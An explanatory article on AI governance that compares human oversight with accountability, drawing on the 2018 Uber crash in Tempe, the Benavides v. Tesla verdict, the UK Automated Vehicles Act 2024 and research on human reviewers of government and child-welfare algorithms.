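# Human oversight and accountability as ways of framing AI governance

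## What oversight and accountability each ask

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and organisational practices meant to control how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system in use and can correct, override or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that most major governance frameworks treat human oversight as indispensable. Some critics think governance should start instead with accountability, by settling who must answer for what the system does, to whom, and with what consequences.

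Oversight and accountability are easy to confuse because one employee can seem to provide both. A lender that assigns someone to monitor an AI system has a person to catch its mistakes and to name as responsible for any that get through. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, objects to this inference. A reviewer may satisfy a rule requiring human involvement and still lack the information, expertise, time or backing to challenge the system. The rule also leaves open who has the power to suspend the system and who accepts responsibility when it fails.

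### Human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, offers a working definition of oversight. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately assigns and trains particular people to monitor a system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the causal power to change it, and many arrangements give a person only one of these.

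People usually classify human oversight by the human's position relative to a loop. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default, and intervenes by exception. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews results in aggregate. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the distinction between "in" and "on" with a causal test of whether the system would still produce an output without the person. A person whose removal would stop the output is a gate, while a person who can redirect the process but isn't needed to run it is a switch. On an older scale of automation, the computer acts at one level only if the human approves, and at the next level unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The human's silence therefore blocks the action at the first of these levels but allows it at the second.

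Baum and Laux also claim that having to click "approve" on every output does not make someone an overseer. They reserve the term for a person outside the default chain who is prepared and positioned to intervene. Most people would call the approver an overseer too, but under either definition, an approver who accepts every output prevents nothing. One person can hold both roles, though someone who helps run a process is badly placed to judge it from outside.

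Each form of oversight also has its own weakness. People who approve individual decisions start to rubber-stamp them as the volume rises, and people monitoring a system become less vigilant over time. Aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to an individual late, if at all. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A person can also exercise oversight before the system acts by setting the limits within which it may operate, and can later revise them.

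In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein finds several reasons in the literature for having a human overseer. The plainest is to improve performance, so that person and system together do less harm than the system alone. Gaube and colleagues build their definition of oversight around this purpose, and researchers can in principle test whether it is met. Another reason is human agency, which has little to do with error rates. Someone may hold that a human being should decide whether another person goes to prison, even if a machine would err less often. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) leans toward this view and ties oversight to a person's capacity to recognise moments that call for reflection or restraint. A third reason is the hope that oversight locates responsibility by putting an identifiable human into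 an otherwise automated process.

Serving one of these purposes can mean failing the others. A reviewer who keeps overriding good recommendations exercises agency but makes performance worse. One who approves everything gives the organisation someone to hold responsible but serves neither of the other purposes. Goldenfein doubts all three rationales. On his reading, empirical studies consistently indicate that oversight does not improve performance, cannot subordinate automation to human agency, and makes the wrong people responsible. He proposes separating three legal forms of oversight instead of treating it as one thing. Gaube and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think that oversight fails easily and that nobody yet understands well the conditions under which it works. But the failure they call most critical, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for harm they lack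 the means to prevent, is close to Goldenfein's complaint about responsibility.

### Accountability

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word from there to its modern use, in which authorities owe citizens an account. Its meanings have multiplied along the way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles that found 113 different conceptions of accountability even within the literature on non-governmental organisations.

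Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. In practice, the actor first reports what it did, and the forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate before passing judgment.

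This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a safety report has been transparent, but it has not given an account in Bovens's sense if no particular person or body can question it about the report. An explanation that the actor was free to withhold doesn't count either. Scholars disagree most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but may still get people redress. Cranefield and Oren report an intermediate view from the scholar Jonathan Fox, who holds that the power to demand answers produces soft accountability, which becomes hard only when someone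 can also impose sanctions or provide compensation. AI developers publish many explanations of their own conduct, and whether these count as accountability depends on which of these views one takes.

The actor can be hard to identify because many people shape what a large organisation does, and some leave before the results appear. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat any member as answerable for all, or judge each individual by what that individual did. Bovens thinks individual judgment is morally the most adequate approach for punishment, but it requires the forum to reconstruct who did what, which pursuing the organisation avoids. AI often involves people from more than one organisation, because the party that develops a system and puts it on the market (the provider) may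 be a different firm from the party that uses it in its own work (the deployer).

Several neighbouring words get used as if they meant accountability. Suppose that a lender's AI system wrongly freezes a customer's account.

| Term | Meaning | The frozen account |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, looking forward | A duty, attached to a role or task, to guard against some kind of harm | The lender must keep the system from freezing accounts without grounds |
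| Responsibility, looking back | A link between a party's conduct and a harm that has happened | The lender released the system without testing it |
| Answerability | Being open to a legitimate demand for reasons | The customer asks why, and the lender owes a reply |
| Blame | A judgment that a party did wrong and has no excuse | The lender knew of the fault and ignored it |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty | A court orders the lender to cover the customer's losses |
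| Control | Power to direct conduct, before or after the fact | A manager can switch the system off |

The line between answerability and blame matters a good deal later on, and Baum and colleagues draw it carefully. A lender that owes an answer may have a justification: on the evidence, the freeze was right. Or it may have an excuse: the freeze was wrong, but the lender could not reasonably have known. Blame becomes a live possibility only when it has neither. They also hold that answerability is strict, meaning that a party owes the answer even when it did everything its role demanded, because it had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Who must compensate whom is a separate question, which they leave open. And responsibility is not a fixed quantity for the parties to divide. The firm that built the system and the party that used it can each owe a full answer for the same harm. (Their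 own theory concerns one individual who delegates to an AI system. Applying it to a company, as here, stretches it beyond what they defend.)

Control is the concept closest to oversight. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among many, since an order or a budget cut directs conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. An off switch works the same way, so an overseer can stop a system without having to give anyone a reason. A company's board can also be required to account fully for a system that no one could stop.

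### What the first question decides

Oversight and accountability are frames because each starts from a different question, which affects what failures people notice and where they place the duty. Someone who begins with oversight asks whether a person could have seen the harm coming and stopped it. They notice failures such as a tired human monitor, a missing alarm or an override that takes too long, and they place the duty on the overseer and whoever trains and equips the overseer. Someone who begins with accountability asks who owed an explanation. The failures they notice include a contract that leaves nobody answerable, a log that nobody kept and a regulator without the power to request one. They place the duty mainly on the organisation.

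The main argument for beginning with oversight is that it can prevent harm. A person who can halt a car may stop it from killing a pedestrian, whereas an inquiry can only follow the death. Human overseers can also catch what technical safeguards miss, including unfair decisions that a machine would not flag as errors. Gaube and colleagues call oversight a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Advocates of accountability can overlook that it also depends on oversight, since a forum can examine only the harms that somebody noticed.

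Accountability covers more decisions than oversight does. An overseer starts work after other people have made many of the important choices. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) lists some of them: whether to deploy the system, how much authority to grant it, what evidence to retain, and which risks to accept. Liability gives the organisation a reason to make those choices carefully, and it can apply whether or not anyone was watching the system. Having a nominal reviewer, meanwhile, can hide bad choices. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgment. Reviewers depend on their employer for nearly all of these.

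The argument from timing loses its force when the overseer cannot keep up. The argument from reach is also limited, because it depends on the prospect of consequences changing behaviour in advance. Bovens thinks it often does, because officials who expect a hostile forum adjust their policies before they meet it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* is more guarded, and argues that a firm must turn its accountability into limits on the system before the system acts. A fine that arrives two years later will lead to such limits only if somebody at the firm considered it at the design stage.

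### Ninety-six seconds

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical case in which an Indian finance company services its loans with an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with limited supervision. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes restructuring. It proposes collection or a freeze for accounts it rates as risky. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

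The agent is also biased against women. The company's records contain no field for gender, but the agent guesses from names which customers are women and proposes harsh action against them more often. To show how an auditor could detect this, Darapaneni and colleagues generated a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts and planted the bias in it. At equal risk, accounts that the agent took to be women's drew adverse action 6 percentage points more often. The agent guessed wrong about 902 account holders, and 314 of them also drew adverse action, so a man could lose access to his money because the agent mistook him for a woman.

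The oversight question is whether the reviewer could have caught the problem. The reviewer probably couldn't have, because the customer's file, taken alone, may look like any other file with some missed payments, and the pattern emerges only across a large number of accounts. More time would help with simpler errors, such as a payment credited to the wrong customer. At ten minutes per proposal, a reviewer gets through 48 a day, so the company would need seven reviewers where it now has one. But even seven careful reviewers, each reading one file at a time, might approve this freeze. Two other forms of oversight would help. Someone over the loop could audit the whole log, or a rule set in advance could block any proposal that relies on an attribute the agent should not use. The oversight question is then about the company's staffing and design rather than the reviewer's attention.

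Accountability starts with the company. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the reviewer's approval does not transfer responsibility to her. Oversight is a control that the company must put in place, and the company still answers for the frozen account. They read approvals given at this pace as evidence that the oversight design failed and left the reviewer as what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person positioned to absorb the blame. A forum with the right powers could ask the company why it let the agent infer gender and why it gave one person three hundred proposals a day. It could order the company to release the account, compensate the man and change the system. The reviewer might still have to account to her employer for her own work, but she would have a good excuse. This is an argument, not settled law, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no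 court has yet divided responsibility between the party that deploys an agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

None of it helps the man pay his rent when the account freezes. He may also never learn that gender was a factor, in which case he will complain about the wrong thing or not complain at all. Whether anyone finds out depends on the log, because an auditor over the loop needs it to spot the bias and a forum needs it to test what the company says.

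This case is easy to diagnose because the defect was planted, and the people who wrote the audit knew what it should find. Real failures are messier, and how much each frame helps to explain them depends on facts that must be established for each failure. These include whether anyone could have noticed the harm and stopped it in time, who had to answer for it afterwards and to which forum, and whether any consequences followed. It also matters whether starting from the other frame would have prevented more of the harm or repaired it better.

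## Self-driving cars: the safety driver and the company

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with experimental software that did all the driving along routes mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as a safety driver, a human on the loop whose job was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data, video from inside the cabin and records of what Vasquez's phone was streaming. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact account of who could have stopped the car.

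### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first picked up Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
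| 2.6 | Reclassifies the object as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Sees a bicycle directly in its path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
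| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected Herzberg in good time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so it did not predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane. Uber later changed both features and simulated the crash. In the simulation, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

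Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the human took over, but it didn't alert the human when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether without exceeding its braking limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

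The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber fixed both problems after the crash and left Volvo's system on when it resumed testing that December.

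Vasquez could probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB's investigators found that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, even allowing for a possible delay in noticing her as the car came out of a curve. But Vasquez had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

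She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

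### The supervision of the supervisor

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is a decline in monitoring that tends to set in when a system seldom fails. It makes the monitor less likely to catch a failure when one occurs. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

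Uber had made the safety driver's task harder about five months earlier. Until then, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. After the change, she had no colleague in the car who might have spotted a hazard or objected to having a television show on.

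A camera was pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber said that spot-checks usually followed a report of an infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no manager responsible solely for safety and no formal safety plan.

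This evidence supports better oversight as much as it supports accountability. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. If Uber had done this a year earlier, Herzberg might well have lived, and nobody would have had to decide who was to blame.

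Arizona's rules are harder for a defender of oversight to explain. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain requirements, including being able to reach a safe condition if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to submit this statement, so Uber didn't. The statement would have provided little accountability, since the state had no process for verifying it. Still, Arizona required less of a company because a human was on board, without checking whether that human could do the job.

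### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, handed the case to another county because they had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote to them that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision on Vasquez and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

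Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The difficulty of doing so would be a strong defence for a driver who had been watching and had only the final alert to go on, but it is a weaker one for Vasquez because the NTSB estimated that watching the road would have given her at least two seconds to respond. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone.

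Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reported, and the governor had suspended its permission to test there eight days after the crash. Each of Bovens's three elements (an explanation, a judgment and possible consequences) was present somewhere, but no single forum both examined the company's conduct in public and had the power to penalise it. The NTSB came closest to hearing a full account. It questioned Uber, judged its safety culture and recommended changes, but by law it doesn't assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. The prosecutor could have brought charges, but her letter gives her conclusion without explaining it.

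Accident investigators avoid assigning blame because people may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish them, and the resulting report can prevent future crashes. This arrangement works badly only if no other body considers who was at fault, which is roughly what happened with Uber.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

The loan company's reviewer was a moral crumple zone because she was placed to absorb the company's blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its designers' reputation, while the nearest operator, who had limited control over what happened, takes the blame.

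She developed the idea from accidents in nuclear power and aviation. At the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died.

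Elish describes a standard for certifying autopilots under which an autopilot has functioned correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A failure in the handover therefore counts as the pilot's, however badly the designers arranged it. Uber's design followed the same logic, allowing the software to misread a pedestrian because a human was there to correct it.

In one respect, Vasquez fits the concept badly. The operators at Three Mile Island had false information, and the Air France pilots faced a confusing emergency. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by steering or braking. Company policy banned phones. Her show was already playing when the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't merely drift during a dull shift. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had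 been looking at the screen used to monitor the car.

Her doubts about the job itself are better founded. The NTSB called the distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because someone can choose to watch television at work and still be doing what many people would eventually do after dozens of uneventful trips. An employer that knows this and still relies on one person to monitor the car, without checking on that person, has made a serious mistake of its own.

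Vasquez was to blame for not watching, so it would be wrong to treat her as an innocent person who absorbed Uber's blame. The concept describes Uber's position better than hers, because her conviction gave the public a culprit while the company's failures never came before a criminal court. As Baum and colleagues point out, responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so Uber could have been held fully answerable without excusing Vasquez.

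### A jury divides the fault

A court did this in a Florida case over a Tesla crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

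McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him and settled separately with the victims' side. The case against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that in August 2025 a federal jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, and put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead, according to Fortune (2025).

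Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla was expected to appeal.

The jury found both the distracted driver and the manufacturer at fault. Vasquez's lawyer wanted that outcome, but no Arizona court considered it. The comparison is limited because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages and order payment, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. McGee was also a customer, while Vasquez was an employee whose whole job was to watch.

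The verdict also depended on Tesla refusing the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla had accepted, the victims would have received compensation, but no jury would have judged Autopilot's design, just as no jury judged the design of Uber's system after Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and drivers kept using Autopilot in the meantime without knowing how a court would divide the fault.

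### Settling responsibility in advance

The UK tried to answer the question in advance of any crash with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. In their 2022 report, the Commissions rejected the idea that a car could count as self-driving while a person had to monitor it. People find it hard to stay alert when they have nothing to do, and the Commissions thought it unrealistic to expect someone whose attention is elsewhere to deal with a burst tyre. They argued that if the law lets people stop watching, it shouldn't punish them for failing to notice something.

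The Act therefore says that a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. This excludes Uber's test car, because Vasquez was there to monitor it. It would also exclude a system like Autopilot, so a driver in McGee's position in Britain would still have a driver's full responsibilities. The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, which addresses the plaintiffs' complaint about Autopilot's name.

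For cars that do qualify, the Act divides the roles as follows:

- The authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm, notes that every authorised vehicle must have one and that a public register must identify it.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is engaged.
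- A licensed operator oversees vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities must take the matter up with the company. They can demand information from it, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company therefore owes an account to a forum that can question and penalise it, whether or not a victim settles.

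The user-in-charge keeps some duties. The immunity covers how the vehicle is driven, including its signals and lights, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge must still be sober and hold a licence. They must also respond to a transition demand, which is the car's signal that they must take control within a set period. The period has to be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car has to deal safely with the situation if nobody responds. When the period ends, the person has a driver's responsibilities again, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

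The Act also protects someone who takes over a car that is already in trouble. They are not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This clause does much to prevent a moral crumple zone, because the person is responsible only for how they drive after the handover, and not for the whole emergency as they would be under the autopilot standard that Elish criticises.

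Holding the company responsible would mean little if any car could be authorised. The Act therefore requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who speed or drive drunk. The government must consult industry, road users and safety groups on the statement, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it.

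Much of this has not yet been implemented. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the Act as light on detail and needing multiple further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the immunity remains untested in late 2026.

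### Immunity and vigilance

Immunity could make people careless. Someone who cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving has less reason to watch the road, and may be absorbed in a film when the transition demand comes. They may also be out of practice when the car meets something it can't handle. Elish cites research showing that pilots' skills decline when automation takes over, and the skills of people who rarely drive would presumably decline too.

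One reply is that the threat of punishment didn't keep Vasquez or McGee watching. Vasquez risked dismissal as well as prosecution, and she still looked away. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because drivers who stay alert for fear of prosecution don't appear in accident reports.

A better reply is that the Act only requires the person to remain able to respond to a signal, which is much easier than watching an empty road for hours. They have a legal reason to respond, because the immunity runs out, and the company has to build a car that can cope if they don't.

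This works only if the car can detect that it needs help. In Tempe, the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded its alert a second later. A transition demand would have been useless by then, but an attentive person could have seen Herzberg well before the software correctly located her. The Act gives up that chance of rescue by allowing people not to watch. Whether that is justified depends on how often a human would have been watching, and on whether regulators refuse to authorise a car that can't recognise a pedestrian crossing the road.

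## Human reviewers of government algorithms

The safety driver in Tempe could have seen the danger by looking up, but public employees who review an algorithm's predictions seldom have such clear evidence. A judge told that a defendant is likely to be arrested again, or a social worker told that a child is likely to end up in foster care, cannot see at the time whether the prediction is right. Many governments still rely on these employees to catch the algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that regulators should stop relying on them, and is the best-known case against giving human oversight a central role.

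Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the system designers and compliance officers whom Gaube and colleagues also count as overseers.

### What the policies ask of a reviewer

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States: the scores used in criminal justice and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The Allegheny tool helps child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Green identified the principle each document emphasised and sorted the documents into three approaches.

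| Approach | Documents | What it expects of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | To take some part in the decision, or to reconsider it later if the person affected asks |
| Emphasising human discretion | 14 | To use professional judgment and override the algorithm when its advice seems wrong for the case |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | To have the authority to disagree, to understand how the algorithm works, and to weigh all the relevant information |

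The restriction on solely automated decisions is modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions of that kind. All ten American documents on risk assessment emphasise discretion. The draft EU AI Act, including what became Article 14, calls for meaningful input.

Green searched for recent legislation and followed up academic literature and news stories, and he chose the American tools because they were already disputed. The collection isn't a random sample, so his counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide. His argument doesn't need that evidence, because it is about whether people can do what any of these policies requires.

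### Can people do it?

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve the results without examining them. Such a ban also seldom applies to the highest-stakes decisions, because a human already makes the final decision in courts and child-welfare offices. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but that helps only those who know about the right and can wait for the review.

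Reviewers with discretion have a harder job, and the research that Green cites finds them making opposite mistakes. Some show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, without enough checking. Fussey and Murray, who studied live facial recognition in London, found that police judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, although nobody had ordered them to follow the system. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain someone whom the tool recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

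*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. This matters because reviewers who trust an algorithm too much on some days and too little on others could still do some good if they intervened in the right cases.

Green finds little support for the usual ways of making human oversight "meaningful". Explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and one experiment found that people were worse at spotting a model's errors when the model was more transparent. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to the other factors they were meant to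 consider. People tend not to realise they are doing this, so telling them to consider all the information may not help.

These findings reflect a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is a harder job than the one they had before.

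A more recent review, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), is less sure about the judges. It separates three questions about risk scores: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. On the first question, it cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These tools therefore rank 27 to 36 percent of such pairs wrongly, which leaves plenty of errors for a reviewer to catch.

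Whether a judge can catch the tool's errors depends on what the judge knows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a misleading impression of the defendant's manner. Review can improve on the tool's score if U improves the judge's prediction more than ε worsens it. The two are hard to tell apart in a courtroom, since a defendant who looks remorseful may not be.

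They conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges override them often, and that evidence on when overriding helps is limited. Green goes further and calls the typical override detrimental. This is hard to prove because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to ignore a recommendation to release. Judges may also detain or sentence for reasons other than risk. Green has good grounds for saying that discretion hasn't delivered the protection that policymakers promised, but weaker grounds for saying that most overrides are mistakes.

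### A trial in which people and algorithm did better together

The best evidence on the other side comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county whose child-welfare agency can't investigate every reported family. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers, each led by at least one supervisor, review new reports and decide which families to visit. They have only minutes for each report and send an investigator in roughly 30 percent of cases.

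For a randomly selected set of families, teams could consult a tool similar to Allegheny's. It gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of decisions. Grimon and Mills then linked the agency's files to hospital records from across the state.

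Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or simply sending investigators to the families with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers from searching through a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed in the home and what the new allegation meant in light of that history. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the workers had said they were unsure.

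This is strong evidence that the tool helped the workers, because teams could see it only for randomly chosen families. The evidence that the workers improved on the tool is less direct. Legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They found that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the algorithm alone, both in protecting children and in sparing Hispanic and low-income families from needless investigation. The tool also seems to have corrected the workers' decisions. Teams that could see it investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, although only 4 percent of the sample was Black and Grimon and Mills urge caution about that result.

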